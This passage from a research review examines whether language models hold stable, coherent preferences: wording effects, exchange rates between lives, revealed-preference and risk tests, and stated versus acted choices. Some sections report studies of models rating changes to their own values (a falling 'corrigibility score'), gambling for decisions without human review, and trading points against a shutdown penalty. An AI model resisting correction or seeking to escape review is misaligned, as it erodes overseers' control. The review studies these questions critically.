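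This can be consistent with the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a shift shared by all answers doesn't affect a correlation. If a new format moved every answer one step up the four-point scale, the shift would be 0.33, nearly three times the difference between countries, but the correlation would still be 1. A model's ratings can therefore change while its ranking stays the same. Averaging over both directions of the scale would also cancel some of the effect, as averaging over two orders does in a forced choice.

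In the second experiment, the models judged job applications. GPT-4o rewrote real cover letters into pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues then changed how they asked for a judgement. The table gives the smallest and largest effects among the six dimensions, and the number of dimensions with a statistically significant effect at the 1 per cent level.

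| Change | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Significant dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 | 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 | 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or no reasons | 0.015 | 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

(Changes with two versions and changes with three use different formulas, so the sizes are only roughly comparable between rows.)

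Changing the number of points on the scale, the most trivial of the four changes, had the smallest effects, and asking for reasons had the largest. Asking for reasons or assigning a different role might reasonably change a rating even if the model's preferences are stable, although Khan and colleagues treat all four changes as ones that should not affect a stable preference. A recruiter who has to explain her rating may notice something she had missed, and a career coach may look for different things in a letter than a manager does. The cover-letter results are therefore good evidence that a model's judgement depends on how much it reasons first, but weaker evidence that it has no stable preferences.

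Khan and colleagues tested five of the leading models of their time but no smaller versions of them, so their results don't show whether stability improves with size. They don't claim that such surveys are invalid, and they allow that models may have stable preferences in narrower circumstances.

### Playing a part

A model's preferences change much more when the prompt assigns it a character. Mazeika and colleagues simulated American politicians by opening the prompt with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.13 for the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump.

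A model that expresses different preferences when told to play a different character isn't incoherent in the ordinary sense, just as an actor who argues for opposite policies in two plays hasn't contradicted himself. A model that ignored the instruction would be failing at its task. But the utilities then describe only the assistant character that the model plays when the prompt names nobody else, and a one-sentence instruction can replace them.

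Khan and colleagues asked the five models to answer the survey questions as people from 15 countries would, and measured how far the answers were from those of real people. The distance was 6.14 times the typical distance between two countries with a prompt adapted from earlier research, and 1.94 times with a prompt that software had optimised using real answers. People from another country were therefore a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model asked to imitate it. This is a reason for caution about using models as substitutes for survey respondents, but poor imitation is weak evidence about whether the assistant's own preferences are consistent.

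They also tested whether a model's answers on a few cultural dimensions predict its answers on the rest. Groupings of countries based on one or two dimensions matched the groupings based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so this test doesn't show that language models are unusually incoherent.

### An option to say "no preference"

Khan and colleagues' most direct challenge concerns the value of human lives. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries used by Mazeika and colleagues, three times in each direction, for a total of 330 answers per scale. One scale had four points, all of which favoured one country or the other. The other had a fifth point in the middle, labelled "No preference".

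On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as it had in the original study. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, and all 11 countries scored 0.50.

This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that order effects reflect indifference. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the countries, and indifference produces an even split once both orders are averaged, the four-point scale should also have given every country about 0.50, but it produced a hierarchy. Either GPT-4o isn't really indifferent when it answers "No preference", or a forced choice can create a ranking among options it is indifferent between.

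Khan and colleagues favour the second explanation, concluding that the outputs are "largely constructed responses" to a particular way of asking. A person who thinks all lives are equal but has to name a country might pick the poorer one, or the one that comes to mind first. Her picks could be quite consistent without showing that she values anyone's life less.

The first explanation is closer to the view of Mazeika and colleagues, who noted from the start that GPT-4o may deny preferring one population to another if asked outright. Developers train assistants to treat people equally, so "No preference" could be a polite stock answer, much as an employer may sincerely deny a prejudice that shows in his hiring. Forced choice is also a standard technique in experimental economics because it brings out leanings that people would not otherwise express.

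Defenders can also argue that a habit of breaking ties would affect the choice only when the two groups are the same size, whereas an exchange rate of ten to one implies that the model would save one Japanese person over nine Americans. Khan and colleagues compared countries without varying the number of lives, so their experiment doesn't rule this out. The next test is to offer "No preference" alongside unequal numbers of lives. If GPT-4o then always saved the larger group, the case for a real bias would be weak. If it still saved one Japanese person over nine Americans, the result would be hard to explain as a tie-breaking habit.

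### Exchange rates between lives

To calculate an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues first estimate the utility of different quantities of the same thing, such as 10 or 1,000 lives saved in one country. They then fit a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = a × ln(N) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a sets how fast utility rises with the number of lives, and b is higher for countries that the model favours. They exclude any curve that fits badly. If Japan and the United States have the same a, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is

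exp( (b for Japan − b for the United States) ÷ a )

With a equal to 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b gives a rate of ten to one. The rate depends exponentially on this gap, so modest changes in utility have large effects on it. Halving the gap, for example, lowers the rate to about three to one. If the two countries have different values of a, the rate also varies with the number of lives at stake.

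The high correlations between wordings are therefore also little evidence that exchange rates are stable. For example, suppose a list contains 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lives in each of two countries. One wording yields an exchange rate of ten to one, and another yields one to one. The two sets of utilities still have a correlation of 0.91, because most of the variation comes from the number of lives, and more lives have higher utility under both wordings. If the second wording instead yields three to one, the correlation is 0.98. A model's ranking of outcomes could thus be quite robust to wording even if the exchange rate changes by a factor of several.

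The same method also implied that GPT-4o values one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The chart of exchange rates for named individuals uses a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. Such a wide range should raise doubts about how literally to take the rates.

It is also unclear how the model interprets the question. The standard prompt presents the options as observations about the state of the world, so it is closer to asking which of two news items the model would rather hear than whom it would rescue. News that doctors in Iceland have cured a hundred people of cholera implies that Iceland has had a cholera outbreak. A reader might reasonably welcome it less than the same news from a country where cholera is common, without valuing Icelanders any less. Prompts could reduce the ambiguity by stating what happens to both groups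 under each option.

*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (Arctotherium, 2025) starts from the original GPT-4o results, in which one Nigerian life is worth roughly twenty American ones, and applies a similar method to newer models. Most of them gave lower values to the lives of men, white people and officers of the US immigration agency ICE. Only xAI's Grok treated the groups equally.

These results suggest that unequal exchange rates are not unique to GPT-4o. They are also evidence that the question format alone doesn't produce them, since Grok's rates were equal on similar questions. But similar procedures may share faults, so agreement between models doesn't show that any one model would give the same rates if the questions were worded differently.

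The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* extends the approach to even newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks people, companies and countries instead of estimating how models value lives. Each model sees every pair once in each order and gives a brief reason before it chooses. If the model chooses differently when the order is reversed, the dashboard records a "tie". This again interprets an effect of order as indifference, but from only two answers, and a single change of choice could equally come from chance.

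The dashboard uses four questions to compare people, including whom the model trusts more to do the right thing and whom it cares about more. Those two rankings could differ without contradiction, since one can care about a person without trusting them. The data on answer order are more useful for judging stability. The Center for AI Safety has published the winner in each order for every pair, so anyone can count how often each model's choice changes when the order is reversed.

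## Choices under risk, delay and a budget

Rewording a question tests whether a model's ranking stays the same, but the hospital's purchasing system needs more than a ranking to decide whether to gamble on a cheap supplier that may go bankrupt, wait two months for a discount, or buy fewer gloves when their price rises. Those decisions depend on how much better one outcome is than another, so the theories that cover them require more than transitivity.

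### Lotteries

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has the expected utility property if its utility for every lottery equals the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model's utility is 1.6 for receiving $100 and −0.4 for receiving nothing. A coin toss between the two should then have a utility of

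0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6

If the model's choices instead put the coin toss level with outcomes whose utility is 0.2, the error is 0.4.

The property applies to utility rather than money. If a guaranteed $40 has a utility of 0.8, the model should take it over the coin toss, even though the toss pays $50 on average. Economists call an agent that chooses this way risk-averse and one that always takes the higher average payment risk-neutral, and both kinds of agent can be fully coherent.

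Mazeika and colleagues estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The gap between the two shrank as MMLU scores rose. They found a similar trend for implicit lotteries, which state no probabilities, with a correlation of −67.6 per cent between the gap and MMLU accuracy. A Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election, for example, is an implicit lottery over possible candidates, so its utility should be a weighted average of the utilities of each candidate winning.

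A model could rank outcomes consistently and still not value gambles at their expected utility. If soup, curry and pizza have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, a coin toss between soup and pizza is exactly as good as curry. If the utilities are 300, 2 and 1, the ranking is the same but the coin toss is far better than curry. The Thurstonian fit estimates utilities from how often a model picks one outcome over another, so they need not also describe how it values gambles. They do so better in more capable models, which is evidence that those models' preferences have structure beyond a ranking.

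The strength of that evidence is unclear. Weak models give noisier utilities, which would increase the error even if their preferences had the property. The test can also be too easy to pass with implicit lotteries. If a model responds mainly to the word "Democrat", it will give all Democratic candidates about the same utility, and any weighted average of those utilities will match the lottery's, whatever probabilities it assigns to the candidates. A more convincing test would use events whose possible outcomes differ widely in utility.

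### Means and ends

People value some things, such as a train ticket, only for what they lead to. To test whether models do the same, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small Markov processes, which are sets of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Each has two starting states and two final states.

In one scenario, working hard leads to promotion 70 per cent of the time and coasting does so 20 per cent of the time. If a model's utilities depend only on the final result, with promotion worth 1 and no promotion 0, then working hard should be worth 0.7 and coasting 0.2. For each scenario, the team looked for values of the two final states that would best reproduce the model's utilities for all four states, then measured the remaining discrepancy, which was much smaller in more capable models.

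A control experiment used unrealistic probabilities, in which hard work made promotion less likely. The discrepancy stayed high, which shows that the method doesn't fit just any set of numbers. But a model that prefers hard work regardless of its consequences would also fit the realistic probabilities and fail to fit the unrealistic ones. Better evidence would be a model that switches to preferring coasting when told that hard work lowers the chance of promotion at this company.

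### Money now or later

To study choices over time, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. From the answers, they estimated how much delayed money a model valued the same as $1,000 now. A model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in ten months values money in ten months at half its face value.

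They compared two formulas for how value falls with delay. Under exponential discounting, value falls by the same percentage every month. Under hyperbolic discounting, it falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as people's valuations tend to. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and the exponential one fitted them poorly. Across models, hyperbolic fits improved with capability and exponential fits got worse. (The main analysis leaves out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.)

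Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its own decisions. Suppose the diner values an amount A, payable in t months, at

value = A ÷ (1 + 0.1t)

She prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, because the later payment is worth only $958 to her now. If both payments are delayed by a year, she prefers the larger one, because $1,150 in 14 months is worth $479 to her now and $1,000 in 12 months only $455. A dealer can exploit this reversal. If she holds a voucher for $1,000 in 12 months, she will pay a small fee today to exchange it for $1,150 in 14 months. After a year, she will pay another fee to change back, leaving her with the original $1,000 minus two fees. An exponential discounter would never make both exchanges, because a two-month delay reduces a payment's value to her by the same percentage whenever it occurs.

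By this standard, models become less coherent as they become more capable, because their choices move further from the exponential pattern that prevents reversals. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise instead that hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future considerable weight, which is true but doesn't make the choices consistent over time. Under the formula above, $1,000 in five years is worth $143, whereas an exponential curve with the same fall in the first month would make it worth about $3.

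The result is weaker evidence of incoherence than it may seem, however. Every question offered an immediate $1,000 as one option, so the reversals were predicted from the curve rather than observed. The same curve can also come from sensible doubts about whether the money will arrive. Suppose the diner puts the chance that the payer will still be solvent after t months at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1t). If the payer has survived for 12 months, the chance that it will last another two is 2.2 ÷ 2.4, or about 92 per cent. Waiting for $1,150 is then worth $1,054 on average, so she sticks to her plan. To distinguish incoherence from doubts about payment, a researcher would have to ask a model to choose between the two payments while both are still in the future, then ask again after telling it that a year has passed and the payer is still in business.

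### Consistency under a budget

Economists have a test of consistency that uses only prices and purchases, so nobody has to state a preference. Suppose the diner has $10 a week to spend on soup and pizza. In the first week soup costs $1 and pizza $2, and she buys two soups and four pizzas. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys four soups and two pizzas.

In the first week, she spent $10 on the first basket when the second would have cost $8, so she seems to prefer the first. In the second week, she spent $10 on the second basket when the first would have cost $8. No utility function in which more food is better can explain both choices.

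The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that arise through a chain of purchases. If her choices show, directly or through a chain, that basket x is at least as good as basket y, she must never have bought y when x was strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits a well-behaved utility function exactly when it satisfies this axiom. (Well-behaved here means continuous, concave and always increasing with quantity.)

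Since one slip is enough to violate GARP, researchers also measure how serious the violations are. The critical cost efficiency index is the largest fraction to which one can shrink every budget, when judging what else the buyer could have afforded, without leaving a contradiction. Shrinking $10 to $8 removes the diner's contradiction, because the other basket is then no longer strictly cheaper. Her index is therefore 0.8, and a fully consistent buyer scores 1. (*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes an exception: a buyer can score 1 despite violating GARP if two baskets cost exactly the same.)

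Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each of four settings, the model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. They gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. They also tested the model with prices quoted as points per unit instead of units per point, and, as a second change, with 11 ready-made baskets instead of a free choice. The table gives the average efficiency index.

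| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, 11 baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the human participants, although it is a weak model by current standards. Simulated buyers who chose at random violated GARP 99.9 per cent of the time, so the test was hard to pass by chance. But restating the prices lowered every one of the model's scores, even though its options stayed the same. The same changes also affected people, but less.

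*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) took a broader approach, listing many elements of rational decision-making from the economics literature, building a benchmark that scores each one, and running it on 14 models of different sizes. Its successor, *STEER-ME* (2025), covers microeconomic reasoning. These benchmarks measure whether a model can do what economic theory recommends, which is useful to know before letting it handle money. But a model could do well because it has learned the theory, without having stable preferences of its own.

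### Larger models and irrelevant options

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a more recent paper, tested 12 models of different sizes, without extended reasoning, on choices between two portfolios described by expected return and risk. All 12 always preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk than the other, and nearly all had transitive preferences in at least 95 per cent of the relevant sets of three portfolios.

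They did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a model chooses portfolio A over B twice as often as the reverse. Adding a portfolio C that is worse than both should leave those odds at two to one. A score of 1 means that the odds between A and B didn't change, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change. Three pairs of models allow a comparison within one family:

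| Models (smaller → larger) | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B → 14B | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 |

In all three pairs, the larger model scored as high or higher on transitivity but lower on independence. Stronger preferences may partly explain the lower scores, because the independence score depends on the change in odds, and a model with stronger preferences can lose more points for the same relative disturbance. In the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model responded two to four times as strongly to differences in return. This can't explain the result for the OpenAI pair, because GPT-4o responded slightly less strongly than the smaller model and still scored lower. The practical effect is limited, since a dominated option mostly changes how strongly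 a model prefers A to B and reverses the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent between them.

### Reasoning and expected value

Reasoning before answering improves consistency in tests of risk. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms that together imply expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence (here a condition on lotteries, not menus). Across families and sizes, models satisfied the axioms more often with thinking switched on. With thinking on, even Qwen3 4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, behaved like a textbook decision-maker on this test, switching sharply from the safe option to the gamble as soon as the gamble paid more on average.

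Reasoning didn't make the model consistent on every task. It strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 per cent chance to one with unknown odds. No single estimate of those odds can justify avoiding both an unknown bet on red and the matching bet on black. The model also accounted poorly for money's loss of value over time. When the prompt told it to feel even mild fear, it stopped gambling altogether.

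*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison across model sizes and generations. The team tested 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes per generation. Each model chose between a 50 per cent chance of 20 imaginary points and a sure amount from 5 to 15 points. They found the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble, and measured how much that amount changed with the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model explained its reasoning.

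Larger models had more stable switching points than smaller ones in every generation, and newer models were generally more stable than older ones. They also moved towards risk neutrality. The full-size models switched at 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1, 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. (The team counts 9.49 as exactly risk-neutral, presumably because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens.)

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends occur because newer models calculate each option's average payment and choose the option with the larger one. This calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. Consistent with this explanation, older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

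Claude Opus 5 is an exception. Its switching point moved by up to 1.46 tokens when the presentation changed, while the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but a higher number on the paper's measures means less stability. Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios.

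In one of these scenarios, the model chose between a guaranteed number of decisions per 100 that it could make without human review and a gamble that would give it either 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45, more than the guaranteed 34, and took the gamble. In one answer, Opus 5 instead accepted a guaranteed 14 and wrote that expected autonomy was the wrong thing to optimise. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its choice. Still, the example shows how a model can be highly consistent because it maximises whatever number is in the prompt.

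Models can give stable answers without maximising expected value. Their answers were stable and cautious when a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. They varied more when the prompt left it unclear whether caution was appropriate. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that answers are stable when a single rule clearly applies, whichever rule it is.

Calculation doesn't fully explain the models' choices either. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about a $10 gamble but gave up about 8 per cent of the expected value to avoid risk at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10 per cent at $10 and 24 per cent at $10 million. These models may have learned people's caution about large sums from their training text, or later training may have taught them to be careful when much is at stake.

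### Preferences or textbook economics?

A model can score high on a budget test by following a very simple rule. If it always spends half its points on each good, it will never violate GARP and will buy less of a good whose price rises. These choices maximize a utility function, so you can't tell from the score whether the model is following the rule or has a considered preference for balance.

One way to separate the two is to keep the numbers the same and change the goods. Someone who divides money fairly with a stranger has no reason to divide her dinner between meat and tomatoes in the same way. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to the answers in all four settings, with one parameter for the weight on the first good (or, for the risky assets, on the better outcome) and another for how readily the chooser substitutes one good for the other. For GPT-3.5, the weight was between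 0.50 and 0.51 in every setting, and the substitution parameter was between 0.47 and 0.52. The human estimates ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 for the weight and from 0.33 to 0.98 for substitution. GPT-3.5 therefore made almost the same trade-offs in every setting, which looks much more like a rule for dividing points than four sets of preferences.

GPT-5.6 Sol's choices raise the same suspicion. Its switching point in the token game was 9.50 whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a human. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a human, so its choices, unlike Sol's, varied with who would bear the risk.

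Researchers can also test AI models on implicit lotteries, which leave out numbers needed to calculate expected utility. A model that has only learned to multiply probabilities by payoffs should do well on explicit lotteries, which state those numbers, and worse on implicit ones. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) offers a way to measure how strongly choices follow expected utility in both kinds of lottery. Its main statistical model assumes that this sensitivity is the same for both, so testing for a gap would require estimating it separately for each.

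Altering a famous problem can reveal that a model has memorised the answer. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The average prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) changes the game's structure to test whether a model's sensible-looking bid reflects a coherent view of the risk. For example, if the prize starts at $2 and the game ends after five tosses, it is worth $5 on average, so a model that still bids $20 is probably repeating a familiar answer.

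An even stricter test is to ask for the same value in two ways and check whether the answers agree. If someone would pay $900 for a laptop and $400 for a tablet, she should want about $500 to swap the laptop for the tablet. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were estimating what a described person would pay, not stating their own preferences.

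These designs will matter more if developers train models to pass the standard tests. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* showed that fine-tuning could give Llama 3.1 8B either of two chosen attitudes to risk, and *GARP-EFM* (2026) is an attempt to improve models by using the structure of revealed preference. Consistency from such training may be useful to a bank or a hospital, but it would provide little evidence about whether coherent preferences emerge by themselves as models become more capable.

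## From stated preferences to actions

A model can rank outcomes consistently, and even budget and gamble consistently, without the ranking affecting what it does. The hospital's purchasing system might name the same favourite supplier however the question is worded, and then order from whichever is cheapest. Consistent answers therefore don't establish that the utilities inferred from them predict behaviour.

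### Saving a painting

Mazeika and colleagues took a first step by letting models answer in their own words. One question asked which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The team counted how often a model named the option that had the highest utility for it among all the possible answers. This share, the utility maximization score, rose with MMLU accuracy and passed 60 per cent in the largest models. A model that picked among ten paintings at random would score 10 per cent. The score may understate how well the answers match the utilities, since naming a close second counts as a miss.

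The fire was hypothetical, and the model's answer had no effect on any painting. The test compares two ways of asking the question, so a high score shows that a model states the same preference in both formats. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, but a model that names the most famous painting in both formats would produce the same result. Noise in the weaker models' fitted utilities may also explain part of the trend.

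### Rating a change of values

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rate changes to their own preferences. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction by the people responsible for it, including changes to its values. For pairs of outcomes, the team described a future in which the model's preference between the two had flipped, then estimated the utility the model assigned to that reversal. They defined the severity of a reversal as the gap between the original utilities of the two outcomes.

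The "corrigibility score" is the correlation between the severity of a reversal in a model's preferences and the utility the model assigns to that reversal. The score fell as models became larger. Severity is the difference between the utilities of the two outcomes. For example, if a model's utilities are 3 for a fall in poverty, 1 for a kayak and 0 for a horse, coming to prefer the horse to the kayak has a severity of 1, the kayak to the fall in poverty 2, and the horse to the fall in poverty 3. If the model assigns these reversals utilities of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the correlation is −1. If the utilities it assigns are unrelated to severity, the correlation is about 0.

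The score shows whether a model rates severe reversals below mild ones, but not how strongly it disprefers either. A model with utilities of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3 for three increasingly severe reversals would also score −1, even though it would prefer all three to receiving a kayak. Random answers give a correlation near 0, so a fall from 0 in the larger models could partly reflect less noise. Severe reversals also tend to be changes most people would consider bad, so someone with no special attachment to her current values could still object to coming to prefer a horse to less poverty.

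Mazeika and colleagues write that their results "do not indicate that present-day models actively resist interventions on their values". To test for resistance, a researcher would have to give a model a chance to obstruct a change to its values and see whether it did.

### Principles, dilemmas and games

Several teams have looked for a gap between the principles that models endorse and their choices in particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' general principles with their decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, a model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then decide what to do when it controls an imaginary trolley. Wang and colleagues don't count that imaginary choice as a test of revealed preference. The principles and decisions diverged substantially, according to the literature review in *Superficial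 Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026).

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked 16 values for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two ways. The stated ranking came from asking the models to compare the values in pairs, and the other from the actions the models chose in dilemmas. The two rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. For both models, privacy came 14th in the stated ranking but first in the ranking based on actions.

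With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings would typically have a correlation of about 0.26, positive or negative. The results therefore show that the models' stated ranking was a poor guide to their choices, but not that they act against their stated values. The models' choices were also more consistent than their statements, especially for Claude. The mismatch may arise because actions in a dilemma serve several values at once. A model that refuses to hand over medical records may be protecting privacy, obeying the law or keeping a promise.

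The measured gap also depends on whether a model has to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that letting models answer the abstract questions neutrally substantially raised the correlation between their stated preferences and their forced choices in the scenarios, because it removed weak preferences from the comparison. When the scenarios allowed neutral answers, many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

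The model gave up nothing in any of these choices, even in the story. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) had models play a game for points in which a maximum score would bring an imaginary penalty, such as shutdown. A model that cared about the penalty should have settled for fewer points. Many combinations of model and penalty showed no trade-off, and some models' behaviour didn't vary at all. This is weak evidence of incoherence, since a model that always takes the points may care only about points, or not believe in the penalty.

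*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from one-off decisions and from strategic games with a partner. Models gave more weight to the partner's payoff in the one-off decisions than in the games. Every model also gave the environment a high weight in the one-off decisions, but this weight was substantially lower in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

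Different beliefs can produce such a gap without any change in preferences. A player who expects her partner to cheat may stop cooperating even though she cares about the environment as much as before. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate beliefs from preferences by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then inferring the preferences that best explain the decision. If the hospital's system rejects a cheap supplier, this method could help show whether it assigns bankruptcy a high probability or treats it as an especially bad outcome. Wang and colleagues describe the coherence in these results as only moderate.

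### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. The pairs were either Quora-style questions or professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark based on real occupations. On the questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. More capable models also had stronger preferences on both sets of tasks.

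Part of the trend in cycles came from models that favoured options in one position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 on the questions, across 14 models, and −0.25 on the professional tasks, across 13 models. The second correlation could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but the filtered results are better evidence on whether more capable models rank the tasks themselves more consistently.

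In another experiment, each model chose between a task and a version twice as long. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, and this difference grew with capability. Nearly every model also preferred "leisure" questions to questions from real people. The team had reverse-engineered the leisure questions from what models write when free to choose a subject, so this preference suggests that models' choices agree with their free behaviour. Style may explain some of the preference, though, because the leisure questions were synthetic and models generally preferred well-written questions.

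These experiments show that choices with consequences can be consistent, but they don't measure whether models' actions match their stated preferences, because the team didn't ask about the same tasks in a separate conversation. It is also unclear whether a model loses anything by doing one task rather than another.

Anthropic has run task-choice tests on its own Claude models. Wang and colleagues report that the results appear in the system cards (reports that a developer publishes about new models) for Claude 4 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos (both 2026). The cards cover five features of tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. For Claude 4, Anthropic turned the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and fixed the rating for doing nothing at 0, so a negative rating means the model would rather do nothing than do the task. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*,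 an outside study, used a similar design on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The opt-out makes these ratings more informative than ratings from forced choices. But a ranking of chosen tasks can't show whether a model's choices match its stated preferences without a stated ranking to compare it with. The cards also cover only one family of models, whose training changed between generations along with their capability.

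Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, collected data on both stated preferences and actions. They first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about, then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms. Each room held 20 letters to answer. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics, while those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism, respectively.

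In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the hostile room cost 2, out of a starting balance of 200. In others, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the hostile room earned 20. Each model had ten sessions under each set of rules. The table shows the average number of letters each model read on favourite topics, followed by the average number of hostile letters it read.

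| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Hostile room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Without coin rewards, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly acted on their stated interests, while Sonnet 3.7 divided its reading almost evenly among the rooms. When hostile letters paid more, both Sonnet models read those most. Opus 4 still read most about its favourite topics, but only by a small margin.

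Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference should have driven visits to the favourite room towards zero, so the visits that remained suggest a strong preference. However, the prices were a weak deterrent, because a model could pay 20 coins once and read all 20 letters, and the coins had no other use. Sonnet 4 didn't grasp that it could stay in a room after paying, and Opus 4 often misjudged how many coins it had left. Some models also collected rewards by walking in and out of the hostile room without reading anything. The models' responses to coins depend on how well they understood the rules as well as on what they preferred, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that it isn't obvious what coins mean to a model.

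### Advice and effort

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect the help it gives, using five unnamed models from two developers. The study ranked 72 possible recipients of donations by each model's stated preferences, then ranked them again by the model's advice, in separate conversations, about which of two recipients a user should support. The two rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often when the question concerned recipients they liked less.

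Recommending a recipient is close to stating a preference for one, though, and doesn't require the model to give anything up. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, and Slama and colleagues point out that models may have taken this as permission to follow their own preferences.

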